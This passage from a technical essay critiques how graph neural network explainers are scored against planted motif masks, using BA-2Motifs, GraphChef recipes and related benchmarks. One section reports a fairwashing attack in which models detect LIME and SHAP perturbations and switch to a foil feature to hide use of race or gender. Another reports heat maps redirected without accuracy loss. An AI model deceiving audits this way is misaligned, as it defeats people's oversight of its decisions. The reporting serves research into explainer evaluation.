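When a network uses the whole house and weights its five nodes equally, $s^*$ is 1 and no explanation can score higher than the exact one, but leaf deletion scores the same. So even when a network uses the motif, a perfect score is weak evidence of faithfulness unless there is some other reason to think the explainer responds to the network.

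### Two causes of the same low score

Suppose a different explainer, applied to a network that does recognise houses, marks three of the five house nodes and two base nodes. The marked house nodes earn 19 points each and the unmarked ones earn 9, which again makes 75, or a score of 0.75. The benchmark gives this explainer, which got two of its five nodes wrong, the same score as the one that reported degrees for the handwritten network, which got nothing wrong.

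A low score can thus mean that the explainer failed or that the network follows another rule. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same ambiguity for any unexpected explanation and points out that looking at the explanation cannot resolve it. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) concludes that a mismatch with ground truth taken from the dataset may not be due to the explainer, because nothing guarantees that the model learned that ground truth. If the ground truth comes from the model itself, for instance from the weights of a logistic regression, any inaccuracy comes from the explainer. However, such models are simple enough to read directly, and people mostly want explainers for models that are too complex for that.

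### GNNExplainer on random graphs

The same ambiguity affects a study that used no motifs. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained networks to tell apart two kinds of random graph, Barabási–Albert and Erdős–Rényi. An Erdős–Rényi graph places a fixed number of edges between random pairs of nodes, so it has few large hubs. Each graph had 300 nodes and about three edges per node.

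Every node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (the share of its neighbours' possible links that exist) and its core number. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a part of the graph where every node has at least $k$ edges within that part. The researchers used three architectures, including GIN, with one to four layers, and all the networks reached 100% accuracy. GNNExplainer gave each feature an importance between 0 and 1.

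Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to matter most, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions. But in most of the networks, degree was no more important than average neighbour degree or core number. Only the clustering coefficient behaved as expected, with low importance throughout. The importances also changed with the number of layers, the size of the node states and the random seed, even though accuracy stayed perfect.

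Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that GNNExplainer is unstable and that its importances do not support general conclusions about the classes. They acknowledge that a different seed may change which features the network relies on, the explanation GNNExplainer produces, or both. But they also say that there should be no variation with the seed, which is too strong, because a faithful explainer should produce different explanations for two networks that have learned different rules.

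The expectation about degree is also open to question, because core number can separate the classes too. In the standard construction of a Barabási–Albert graph with three edges per new node, nearly every node has a core number of 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size, degrees average 6 but roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so about 6% of the nodes, or 19 out of 300, have fewer than three edges and therefore core numbers below 3. A network could classify the graphs by detecting such nodes alone, and an explainer that ranked core number first would then be right. Like a planted mask, the theoretical expectation is treated as ground truth even though the network may rely on something else.

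In a second experiment, the researchers made random versions of four real networks: the internet, US airports, human protein interactions and a web of trust between users. The "0k" versions preserve only the numbers of nodes and edges. The "1k" versions also preserve the list of degrees, and the "2k" versions preserve how often nodes of any two given degrees are linked. Accuracy was again perfect, and the importances again varied. In several cases, the importance of average neighbour degree rose as that of degree fell. This could be instability, but two graph networks could also be making the same calculation from different inputs, since one round of message passing is enough to compute neighbours' degrees from the degree feature alone.

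The published comparison changed the network's seed, so it cannot show how much of the variation came from GNNExplainer rather than the network. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on one trained network, with a new random start each time, would isolate the explainer's variation. Shuffling one feature at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy would give a rough check on which features that network uses.

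### The house's extra edge

A defender of the planted mask can point out that the house causes the higher count. Removing the edge a–b under the roof would turn the house into a cycle and change the network's prediction.

All of this is correct, but deleting any other edge, whether in the house or at the far end of the tree, also lowers the total to 50 and changes the answer to "cycle". Edge a–b differs only in how the graph came to have 26 edges, and the network has no information about that. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. The extra edge makes the house a good explanation only in the first sense.

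A stronger version of the objection is that someone may want to know why the network answered "house" for this graph when it would have answered "cycle" for the matching cycle graph. The edge a–b is a reasonable answer, because it is the only difference between the two graphs. But this answer doesn't score well against the mask either. An explainer that marks only a–b has an edge AUROC of 70/120, or about 0.58. Marking only nodes a and b gives a node AUROC of 0.70, which is lower than the 0.75 for reporting every node's degree. A perfect score also requires marking the motif's other three nodes, which are the same in both graphs.

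### Comparing explainers on the same network

Benchmarks usually run all explainers on the same trained network, but a mismatch between the network and the mask can still affect some explainers more than others. It can therefore distort their ranking as well as lower their scores.

The mismatch would leave the ranking of explainers unchanged if it lowered every score by the same amount. In the worked example, it lowers the score of the exact explanation by 0.25, lowers that of the explanation that misses the hubs by 0.10, and leaves that of leaf deletion unchanged. Using the same network ensures that differences in score come from the explainers, but a difference can still favour the wrong one. Rankings of explainers have reversed between older benchmarks and ones rebuilt so that networks must use the planted evidence.

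### Averaging over networks

Another suggestion is to train many networks and average the scores. Suppose that a share $p$ of the networks use total degree and the rest recognise the house. On the house graph above, an exact explainer then averages

$$0.75\,p + 1.0\,(1-p) = 1 - 0.25\,p$$

while leaf deletion averages 1.0 for every value of $p$. Averaging reduces errors that go in both directions. Here the error always favours the motif, so a larger number of networks only measures the wrong ranking more precisely.

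The average also depends heavily on the choice of networks. In the follow-up by Fontanesi and colleagues, CAM's motif score on GridHouse averaged about 0.92 for GIN and 0.75 for PNA across depths of one to five layers.

Averaging scores across architectures could help if researchers knew each network's rule and matched the mask to it, but that matching would already solve the problem. Reporting each architecture separately is more informative because it at least shows that something other than the explainer affects the score. In their first paper, Fontanesi and colleagues similarly warn that an explainer may underperform on some architectures because the mask doesn't match what those networks learned.

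### Grading the network and explainer together

Another defence is that the mask does not isolate the explainer but does not have to, because the score grades the network and explainer as a combined system. The best evidence for this view comes from *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023), which used chest X-rays with masks that radiologists had drawn around diseased regions. In an earlier benchmark, Saporta and colleagues had found that heat maps often missed these regions and had concluded that the explanation methods were unreliable. Baniecki and colleagues suspected that the models might be responsible.

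They trained an image classifier and explained it with Grad-CAM, a relative of CAM for image networks. Then they trained two altered versions, adding a penalty to the usual classification loss equal to the mean squared difference between the heat map and a target. The target was the radiologists' mask for one version and everything outside the mask for the other. The table gives each version's AUC for detecting the disease and its hit rate, the share of images in which the heat map's highest point falls inside the mask.

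| Condition | Network | AUC for detecting the disease | Hit rate of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Trained towards the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Trained away from the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened central chest) | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Trained towards the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Trained away from the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

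The explainer was Grad-CAM in every row. For the second condition, its hit rate was 0.00 on one network and 0.93 on another that detected the disease equally well. Someone who tested Grad-CAM on only one of these networks would have concluded that it was either useless or nearly perfect.

Baniecki and colleagues turn this into a measure of robustness. They train one version of a system towards the masks and another away from them, then take the difference between the two alignment scores. A large difference means someone could redirect the explanations without a noticeable loss of accuracy. One of the largest differences was for a vision transformer explained with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The share of its top-ranked pixels inside the mask differed by 0.243 between the two versions, while their average AUROCs for detecting disease were 0.724 and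 0.723.

The experiment does not show whether the extra training changed which parts of the X-ray the classifier used or only the heat maps. Baniecki and colleagues note that earlier work had also altered explanations without reducing accuracy. In either case, the hit rate cannot be used to grade Grad-CAM alone.

Grading the network and explainer as one system makes sense for checking whether a doctor will see heat maps in the expected places. It does not justify ranking explainers, because a ranking attributes the system's score to the explainer alone. A high score also does not show that the system's decisions depend on the marked evidence. For example, the handwritten degree network paired with leaf deletion has perfect accuracy and a perfect mask score, but the network would still classify a cycle graph with one extra edge as a "house". The warning in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is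 Wrong* therefore also applies to the combined system.

### Telling equally accurate models apart

Explanations can help a developer choose between models that perform equally well. If one network counts edges and another recognises houses, the developer would want explanations that reveal the difference. An explainer that marks the house for both networks gets a perfect score but hides the difference.

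Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about ideal explanations in general in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly in different ways. If a benchmark uses the same ideal explanation for every model in the set, explainers score higher when they give the same explanation for every model.

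Their example is a linear model with two input features:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2$$

Common scores check whether an explanation agrees with the coefficients $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ on the most important features, their order and their signs. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, an earlier paper by Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), gives the example of two models with coefficients (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98). The first model barely uses $X_2$, and the second uses both features almost equally. Any explanation that gives both features positive importance and ranks $X_1$ higher gets full marks for both models.

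This example is milder than the planted-motif case because its ground truth changes with the model. The scores don't reflect that change because they depend only on order and sign. AUROC also depends only on order, but with a planted motif the ground truth stays the same even when the network uses a completely different rule.

Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE that needs no ground truth. It applies to tables of data and tests whether the features an explanation calls important are enough to predict the model's output:

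1. For each data point, take the $n$ features that its explanation ranks highest.
2. Using only those features, find the $k$ most similar points in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the data point from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Report the share of data points for which this prediction is correct.

The score depends on the model's outputs rather than the true labels, so the model's mistakes count as behaviour to explain. In one demonstration, the data form four clusters around the points (±2, ±2), and the model's output depends only on whether $X_1$ is positive. For a point in any cluster, an explanation that names $X_1$ scores about 1.0, because the point's neighbours along $X_1$ all have the same output, while an explanation that names $X_2$ scores about 0.5.

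The main experiment concerns fairwashing, the practice of producing explanations that hide a model's discrimination. The researchers recreated a known attack on LIME and SHAP, two explainers that query a model on artificially altered inputs. The attacked models use race or gender on realistic data but switch to a harmless "foil" feature on the altered inputs, so the explainers report the foil. For each of ten such models, across three datasets on credit and crime, the researchers wrote explanations by hand that named either the protected feature or a foil, then checked which explanation did better on each score.

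AXE scored the correct explanation above the foil for all ten models. One rival score perturbs the features that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes. It failed on three of the models. The other does the same with the features marked as unimportant, and it failed on seven. On German credit data with a model built to fool LIME, AXE gave 1.00 to the correct explanation and 0.68 to the foil, while the score that perturbs important features gave them 0.032 and 0.148. Both rival scores query the model on altered inputs, much as LIME and SHAP do, so the same trick can fool them. The experiment includes no score based on ground truth, so it does not directly test whether AXE does better than comparison with an ideal explanation.

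AXE would not correct the reversal on BA-2Motifs. Suppose we describe each graph by two features, its total degree and whether it contains a house. The handwritten network answers "house" for every graph with a total degree of 52 and for every graph with a house. Either feature predicts the output perfectly, so AXE gives both explanations 1.0 even though the network uses only one of them. AXE uses only the model's outputs on the dataset, so it cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on every graph in it.

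Adding the right graphs would break the tie. Suppose the dataset has 500 house graphs, 500 cycle graphs and 500 more cycle graphs with an extra edge joining two leaves of the tree. The network classifies the new graphs as "house" because their total degree is 52. Total degree still predicts every classification, so its AXE score stays at 1.0. But the score for the presence of a house falls to about two thirds, because the network now classifies half of the 1,000 graphs without a house as "house".

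## A network that recognises houses and calls everything else a cycle

GraphChef (Müller et al., 2024) is a GNN built from decision trees. Unlike the handwritten network, it learns its decision rule by training, and anyone can then read the rule without an explainer. On BA-2Motifs, the rule detects houses and predicts "cycle" whenever it finds too few house nodes.

### Turning layers into decision trees

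In a GIN, a node's state is a list of real numbers, which is hard to interpret. GraphChef starts from the same design but limits each state to one of a few categories, at most ten in these experiments. A function called Gumbel-softmax pushes each layer's output towards a single category while still allowing training by gradient descent. Adding up the neighbours' states then gives the number of neighbours in each category.

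Categories also make it possible to replace the small neural network inside each layer. As Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) explain in *DT+GNN*, an earlier version of the work, they pass the training graphs through the trained network and record every layer's inputs and outputs. They then fit a decision tree to each layer's records. A tree can ask three kinds of question about a node:

- Which category is it in?
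- Does it have more than a certain number of neighbours in a given category?
- Does it have more neighbours in one category than in another?

The first trees are too large to read, so Müller and colleagues prune them. They replace a question with a fixed answer when doing so neither lowers validation accuracy nor pushes training accuracy below it. On BA-2Motifs, pruning cut the average number of questions in the whole model from 141 to 13. Test accuracy stayed at 1.00, the same as an ordinary GIN's.

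### The recipe for BA-2Motifs

Müller and colleagues call the resulting set of trees a recipe. For BA-2Motifs it has four layers and an output step:

1. The first layer sorts nodes by degree into leaves (degree 1), nodes of degree 2, and nodes of degree 3 or more.
2. The second layer keeps these three groups under new labels.
3. The third layer marks house candidates. A candidate is any node, other than a leaf, with more neighbours of degree 3 or more than leaf neighbours.
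4. The fourth layer counts a node as a house node if at least two of its neighbours are candidates.
5. The output is "house" if the graph has at least five house nodes and "cycle" otherwise.

The earlier house, with roof tip r, upper corners a and b, and lower corners c and d, illustrates this. Suppose c is joined to a base node of degree 3 or more. The cycle in the table is this house without the edge a–b, and the counts include only neighbours inside the motif.

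| Node | Candidate in the house? | Candidate neighbours | Candidate in the cycle? | Candidate neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | yes | 2 | no | 1 |
| a | yes | 3 | yes | 1 |
| b | yes | 3 | no | 1 |
| c | yes | 2 | yes | 2 |
| d | yes | 2 | yes | 1 |

All five nodes of the house pass the fourth step. In the cycle, only c passes, because it is the only node with two candidate neighbours. Nodes in the base tree can pass too, but the perfect accuracy implies that no cycle graph in the test sets reaches five passing nodes in total.

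The recipe never checks for a cycle. If the cycle were missing, the count would normally still be below five, so the answer would still be "cycle". Yet the ground-truth mask for a cycle graph marks the five cycle nodes as the reason for the prediction.

### How a constant makes one class the default

A network with two classes computes a score for each and chooses the higher. Let $n$ be the number of house nodes it has found. A last layer that reproduces the recipe's output step could be

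$$z_{\text{house}} = n, \qquad z_{\text{cycle}} = 4.5$$

The 4.5 is a bias term, a constant that the layer adds whatever the input is. The usual conversion to probabilities gives

$$p(\text{cycle}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,n-4.5}}$$

The network assigns "cycle" a probability of 98.9% with no house nodes and 97.1% with one, as in the example above. That node is the only one in the cycle that affects the output, and it slightly weakens the prediction. With five house nodes, the probability of "cycle" falls to 37.8% and the prediction changes to "house".

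*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* warned in 2021 that a network may recognise one class's motif and assign everything else to a default class. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the problem, an explainer cannot find the default class's motif because the network doesn't use it.

Removing the bias term from the last layer would not prevent this. Every BA-2Motifs graph has 25 nodes, so a network with sum pooling can produce the same constant by adding 0.18 per node to the "cycle" score.

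Default classes also occur on real data. GraphChef's recipe for Reddit-Binary, a dataset of comment threads, labels a thread as question-and-answer if at least 15 users fit a certain pattern of replies, and as a discussion otherwise. Nobody would draw a mask for "discussion", but BA-2Motifs includes one for "cycle".

### What explainers do with an absence

A heatmap gives scores to nodes or edges that are in the graph. It has no place for the reason behind "cycle" here, which is that the graph lacks a house. Different explainers handle this in different ways, and none of them has grounds for marking the whole cycle:

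- CAM leaves out the 4.5, which belongs to no node.
- Plain gradients of $z_{\text{cycle}}$ are zero everywhere, because a constant does not change with the input.
- With integrated gradients, the scores for $p(\text{cycle})$ add up to −0.018 if the blank input gives $n=0$.
- GNNExplainer can return an empty set of edges, because that preserves the prediction.

GraphChef can also produce heatmaps, but its heatmap for a cycle graph is misleading. In a 2022 example from Müller and colleagues, only one node in the cycle received high importance. A likely cause is that the low number of house nodes decides the prediction, and the method attributes that number to whichever nodes it counted. In the worked example this would be c, the node that most resembles part of a house. Müller and colleagues warn that the explanation scores for cycles cannot be trusted.

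The faithfulness measure that Agarwal and colleagues use, which reruns the network on the top-scoring part of the graph, doesn't help with the default class either. If the explanation for a cycle graph is two leaves from the far end of the tree, $n$ falls from 1 to 0 and the measure is about 0.01, which is nearly perfect. Almost any small part of the graph would score as well.

A counterfactual explainer searches for a small edit that changes the prediction. If it can add edges, it can explain a prediction by what the graph lacks. A cycle graph has 25 edges out of 300 possible pairs of nodes, so 275 edges could be added. Exactly five of these, the ones that join two non-neighbouring nodes of the cycle, would create a house. Only those five would change the prediction of an exact house detector, while any of the 275 would change the prediction of the handwritten degree network. The successful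 edits therefore distinguish two rules that give the same predictions on every graph in the benchmark.

### Scoring each class separately

The mask is wrong for both classes when a network uses total degree. With GraphChef's rule it is right for house graphs and wrong for cycle graphs. An average over all the graphs hides this difference, as a comparison of exact explanations shows:

| Decision rule | Exact explanation | AUROC, house graph | AUROC, cycle graph | Average |
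|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total degree | The degree of each node | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| "House" if there is a house, otherwise "cycle" | The five house nodes, or equal scores if there is no house | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first row uses the example graphs from the previous section and ranks nodes by degree in both classes. The averages are nearly the same, but the scores by class are quite different. Reporting them separately takes no extra work, and a score near 1 for one class with a score near 0.5 for the other is a reason to suspect that the network treats one class as the default.

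It is not proof, since an explainer could simply be bad at marking cycles. A network could also detect cycles and answer "house" otherwise, and it would be just as accurate. Dropping the cycle graphs from the evaluation is therefore safe only if the evaluator already knows the network's rule.

### B-XAIC's test for a uniform explanation

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, use a different correct explanation when the feature being tested for is absent. Their benchmark contains 50,000 real molecules and seven yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a molecule contains boron or has more than four rings. If a molecule contains no boron, no atom is more relevant than any other, so the correct explanation gives every atom equal relevance. They call this a null explanation, and it applies to 97.8% of the molecules in the boron task.

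To test for it, Proszewska and colleagues look for outliers among an explainer's scores with the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores. An explanation gets 1 if no score lies far outside that range and 0 otherwise. Where a substructure does decide the label, they use AUROC as usual. The table shows results for atoms on a GIN, averaged over tasks. The last row is a calculation for an explainer that always gives every atom the same score.

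| Explainer | Null explanations | Substructures (AUROC) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Same score for every atom | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Gradient methods tend to find the right atoms when there are some, but often highlight atoms even when none are right. GNNExplainer and GraphMask do better on null explanations, but their AUROCs are close to chance. The two columns are useful only when read together, and their average is a poor summary because an explainer that always returns equal scores has a higher average than all eight methods tested on atoms.

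On BA-2Motifs, this test would correct the error for cycle graphs. Leaf deletion, which scores 1.0 against the mask, assigns a value of 1 to five nodes and 0 to the other twenty. The interquartile range is therefore 0, so the five marked nodes count as outliers and the explanation fails the test.

But the test checks for outliers, which is not quite the same as checking for uniformity. An explanation passes if half the atoms score 0 and half score 1, because there are no outliers, but fails if 30 atoms score 0.500 and one scores 0.501. Measuring the spread directly and comparing it with the spread the explainer normally produces on that network would avoid both results.

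Like a planted mask, a null explanation rests on an assumption about the network. It is correct if the network treats "no boron" as the default, but a network could in principle use other features of boron-free molecules as positive evidence. Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that their models use the intended chemistry. Elsewhere they take GIN's near-perfect performance as a sign that it uses that chemistry, but BA-2Motifs shows why that inference is weak.

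The performance on some tasks is also less impressive than it looks. GIN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 93.0% for detecting rings of more than six atoms, but only 5.5% of the molecules have such a ring. If the F1 score is an average weighted by class size, a model that always answered "no" would get about 91.8%. A poor explanation on this task may therefore reflect a network that mostly answers "no".

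### BA-Neg and classes defined by a missing motif

With two classes, a network needs to detect only one motif. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, built BA-Neg, a benchmark with four classes of 300 graphs each. Its graphs contain a house, a cycle, both or neither. A network that uses the motifs has to detect both, because a graph belongs to the "house" class only if it contains a house and no cycle. An ordinary three-layer GIN reached 100% test accuracy.

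Lu and colleagues explain this GIN with TreeX, a method that groups the network's node states into recurring subgraphs, called concepts, and learns rules about which concepts are present or absent. For example, one rule that supports "house only" requires concept 2 to be present and concept 7 to be absent. TreeX combines the rules that apply to a graph and passes the result through the GIN's final classifier to reconstruct the GIN's output.

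The reconstructed class probabilities had an average agreement of 92.3% with the GIN's. When Lu and colleagues removed the explainer's ability to refer to absent concepts, agreement fell to 71.6%. On BA-2Motifs, the same change reduced agreement only from 97.2% to 94.8%. They conclude that the GIN can learn to use the absence of a concept as evidence, and that an explainer needs a way to express this.

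The second conclusion is well supported, since TreeX plainly needs negation to reproduce the outputs. The first doesn't follow, because average degree separates all four classes. The graphs have 35 to 45 nodes and 34 to 47 edges, which fits a tree as the base graph, and the earlier formula $2 + 2(k-1)/N$ then gives:

| Class | Extra edges $k$ | Average degree |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1.943–1.956 |
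| Cycle | 1 | 2.000 |
| House | 2 | 2.044–2.057 |
| Both | 3 | 2.089–2.114 |

The GIN used mean pooling, which makes average degree easy to compute. If it classified the graphs by average degree, its outputs would still match the labels, and rules with negation would still reproduce those outputs better, because the labels depend on absent motifs. Testing the network on a plain tree with one extra edge between distant nodes would help show whether it uses this rule. Such a graph has an average degree of exactly 2, so the degree rule gives "cycle", whereas a network that detects the motifs should output "neither".

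Villia and colleagues extend BA-2Motifs differently. They remove one edge from the motif in a third of the graphs and make those graphs a third class. A network can then no longer call every graph without a house a cycle, because the graphs with broken motifs have no house either. The total-degree rule also fails, since a house with a missing edge has as many edges as an intact cycle. However, removing the edge a–b from a house leaves an intact cycle, so unless the designers excluded that edge, about one in six of the broken houses is a cycle graph with the wrong label.

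### Whether an ordinary GIN uses the same rule

GraphChef's recipe describes GraphChef exactly, but it may not describe the GIN, which Müller and colleagues trained separately. Two networks can be equally accurate and still follow different rules.

GraphChef's design also makes the degree shortcut difficult to use, because its output step is a decision tree over node counts, like the baseline that reached only 0.82. An ordinary GIN doesn't have this difficulty.

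Published statistics on BA-2Motifs resolve an earlier doubt about whether total degree separates every graph in the dataset. If each edge is listed in both directions, a cycle graph should have 50 entries and a house graph 52. Lu and colleagues report a minimum of 49, a median of 50.5 and a maximum of 52. The odd minimum means that the file lists some edges in only one direction. The median means that 500 graphs have at most 50 entries and 500 have at least 51. No cycle graph should have more than 50, so the 500 graphs with at least 51 must be the house graphs, and a cut-off at 50.5 separates the two classes without exception.

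Pruning raises another doubt about how far the recipe generalises. If the unpruned trees checked for both houses and cycles, but the house check alone gave perfect accuracy, pruning would delete the cycle check as redundant. The published recipe therefore cannot show whether the network had learned to detect cycles before pruning. The unpruned trees could show this, but someone would have to read roughly 141 questions.

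A preference for short rules may also explain why another rule-learning method produced the same result. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) reduces BA-2Motifs to the rule that a house implies class 0, and presents this as the exact minimal logic of the benchmark. The rule is minimal because it leaves out the cycle. Ordinary training has no step that removes redundant evidence, so a GIN could well use both motifs.

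One earlier result suggests that some GINs respond to the cycle. Integrated gradients had an average AUROC of 1.0 against the motif on one GIN. If that average included cycle graphs, integrated gradients ranked all five cycle nodes above the other nodes in those graphs, which would be odd for a network that detected only houses. But the method gave misleading explanations of other networks in the same experiment.

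Two altered graphs would give more direct evidence, because three possible rules produce different pairs of answers on them:

| Decision rule | 25-node tree with no motif | Cycle graph with an extra edge between two leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Total degree | cycle | house |
| Detects houses, default "cycle" | cycle | cycle |
| Detects cycles, default "house" | house | cycle |

The network was not trained on graphs like these, so its prediction for any one of them could be arbitrary. Testing a few hundred of each kind would show whether the predictions follow one of the three patterns. If the predictions vary from tree to tree, the network is probably using some other rule.

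## Node labels that need only part of the motif

GraphChef's rule for BA-2Motifs checks for the whole house motif, but on three older benchmarks its rules can label a node correctly from only part of the planted motif. Ying and colleagues built these benchmarks in 2019 to test GNNExplainer, and each is a single large graph with labelled nodes.

Tree-Cycles starts from a balanced binary tree, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. It attaches six-node cycles to random nodes, and the network predicts whether a node belongs to a cycle. Tree-Grid uses 3×3 grids instead of cycles. BA-Shapes attaches houses to a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes and adds random edges as noise. Its four labels distinguish nodes at the top, middle and bottom of a house from each other and from nodes outside the houses.

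For a node inside a motif, the ground-truth mask is the whole motif. Evaluators usually explain only these nodes, so they don't have to define a mask for a default class.

Müller and colleagues compared GraphChef on these datasets with ordinary decision trees. Without node features, a decision tree can only guess the commonest label. Adding each node's degree improves it a lot:

| Dataset | Nodes | Commonest label | Tree with degrees | GraphChef | GraphChef's match with the masks |
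|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 871 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Tree-Grid | 1,231 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BA-Shapes | 700 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The middle three columns are accuracies. For the last column, Müller and colleagues took as many of GraphChef's highest-scoring nodes as the mask contains and computed the share that are in the mask.

### Degree 2 in Tree-Cycles

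In a balanced binary tree, leaves have degree 1, the root has degree 2 and all other nodes have degree 3. In an attached cycle, five nodes have degree 2, and the node that joins the tree has degree 3. Knowing whether a node has degree 2 is therefore almost enough to predict its label.

There are some exceptions. Ying and colleagues describe 80 cycles, but a 511-node tree in an 871-node graph leaves room for only 60. The cycle node at each of the 60 joins looks like a tree node. A leaf with a cycle attached has degree 2, so it looks like a cycle node. Since half of the tree's nodes are leaves, this should happen about 30 times. Including the root, there are about 91 errors, for an accuracy of 0.90.

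The published 0.84 is lower, probably because of extra edges. Müller and colleagues count 971 edges in the file, but the tree, the cycles and one joining edge per cycle make up only 930. The other 41 edges each change the degrees of two nodes, which is enough to explain the gap.

GraphChef deals with most of the exceptions by also checking the neighbours' degrees:

1. Sort the nodes into degree 1, degree 2, and degree 3 or more.
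2. Mark every node that has more neighbours of degree 2 than leaf neighbours.
3. Label the marked nodes "cycle", along with any node whose neighbours are all marked.

All six cycle nodes pass step 2, including the joining node, which has two neighbours of degree 2. The recipe misclassifies three nodes at the top of the tree. The root's two children pass step 2 because the root has degree 2, and the root then passes step 3. With only three errors in 871 nodes, the accuracy still rounds to 1.00.

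Step 2 depends only on nodes within two edges of the target. In a six-node cycle, the node opposite the target is three edges away, so it cannot affect the mark. A correct explanation of the mark therefore includes at most five of the six cycle nodes. This gives a match of 5/6, or 0.83, which is close to the published 0.84.

Müller and colleagues are inconsistent about this score. In the main text, they say it does not show room for improvement, because the recipe doesn't need the full motif. In the appendix, they say the explanation scores for cycles cannot be trusted, because the explanations cover only part of the motif. The main text is right, since this recipe uses only part of the cycle.

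### The opposite corner in Tree-Grid

The corners of a 3×3 grid have degree 2, the midpoints of its sides have degree 3 and its centre has degree 4, apart from the extra edge at the joining node. Degree is less informative here because most inner tree nodes also have degree 3. The baseline's 0.76 is about the accuracy a decision tree would get by labelling every node "grid" except those with degree 1. This rule is correct for all 720 grid nodes and for the roughly 216 leaves with no grid attached, or about 936 of the 1,231 nodes.

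GraphChef starts from the corners and works inwards:

1. Sort the nodes by degree, as in Tree-Cycles.
2. Mark nodes with more neighbours of degree 2 than leaf neighbours. In a grid, these are the midpoints.
3. Label a node "grid" if it has more marked neighbours than neighbours that are leaves or parents of leaves. This finds the corners and the centre.
4. Also label a node "grid" if at least two of its neighbours passed step 3. This adds the midpoints.

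A corner gets its label in step 3, after three rounds of collecting information from neighbours. These are the distances of the nine grid nodes from the top left corner:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Starting from one corner of the grid, three rounds of message passing reach every node except the opposite corner, which is four edges away. Deleting that opposite corner would leave the prediction unchanged, so a correct explanation contains at most eight of the nine nodes in the mask.

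Müller and colleagues attribute the imperfect match on Tree-Grid to this missing node. The average match would be 0.95 if explanations for the four corners matched 8/9 of the mask and the other five matched all of it, and 0.89 if every explanation missed one node. The published 0.93 lies between these values, so it fits their account reasonably well.

### Low-degree surroundings in BA-Shapes

The house nodes of BA-Shapes stand out by their low degree because the base graph is dense. The published total is 2,055 edges, and the 80 houses and the edges joining them to the base graph account for 560 of these. That leaves about 1,495 edges for the 300 base nodes, or an average degree of about 10. A house node has only two or three edges inside the house, and usually at most one more.

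Degree alone can therefore separate houses from the base graph almost perfectly, but it cannot separate the top of a house from the bottom corners, which also have two edges inside the house. A decision tree that labelled all of these nodes "bottom" would get only the 80 tops wrong, for an accuracy of 0.89, not far above the baseline's 0.86.

GraphChef labels a node "outside" if at least four of its neighbours have degree 4 or more, and treats all other nodes as house nodes. House nodes with three neighbours in the house are middle nodes. Of the rest, top nodes have two middle neighbours and bottom nodes have one. GraphChef therefore separates the house from the base graph by whether a node's surroundings have few edges, and uses the arrangement of the house only to determine a node's position within it.

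### Whether these rules are shortcuts

Müller and colleagues call GraphChef's solutions legitimate, though easier than the benchmark's designers expected. This is partly fair, because these rules mostly rely on nodes in or next to the motif, whereas the average-degree rule on BA-2Motifs gives weight to edges anywhere in the graph. The ground-truth mask is therefore in roughly the right place, but it includes more than the rules use.

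Still, the Tree-Cycles rule is a shortcut, because it fits the labels without recognising a cycle. Suppose a path of six nodes hangs from the tree by one end. Counting from the tree, the first four nodes and the last one have more neighbours of degree 2 than leaf neighbours, so they pass step 2. The fifth has one of each, but both its neighbours are marked, so it passes step 3. GraphChef's recipe would label all six nodes "cycle" even though there is no cycle.

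A rule can be legitimate, in that the training task permits it, and still be a shortcut. The Tree-Grid rule is a less clear case because it responds to much of the grid's shape and, for some nodes, ignores only a small part. For testing explainers, though, whether we call the rule a shortcut matters less than the error in the mask, which makes a faithful explainer lose points for leaving out nodes that had no influence on the prediction.

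### Himmelhuber's test of smaller motifs

Most networks don't have readable rules like GraphChef's. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) tested whether an ordinary network needs the whole house motif. They used a three-layer graph convolutional network, which combines neighbours' states with weights that depend on degree. For nodes in BA-Shapes, they compared the network's predictions from three inputs: the house alone, the target node alone, and the whole receptive field, meaning everything within the network's reach.

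They measured the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

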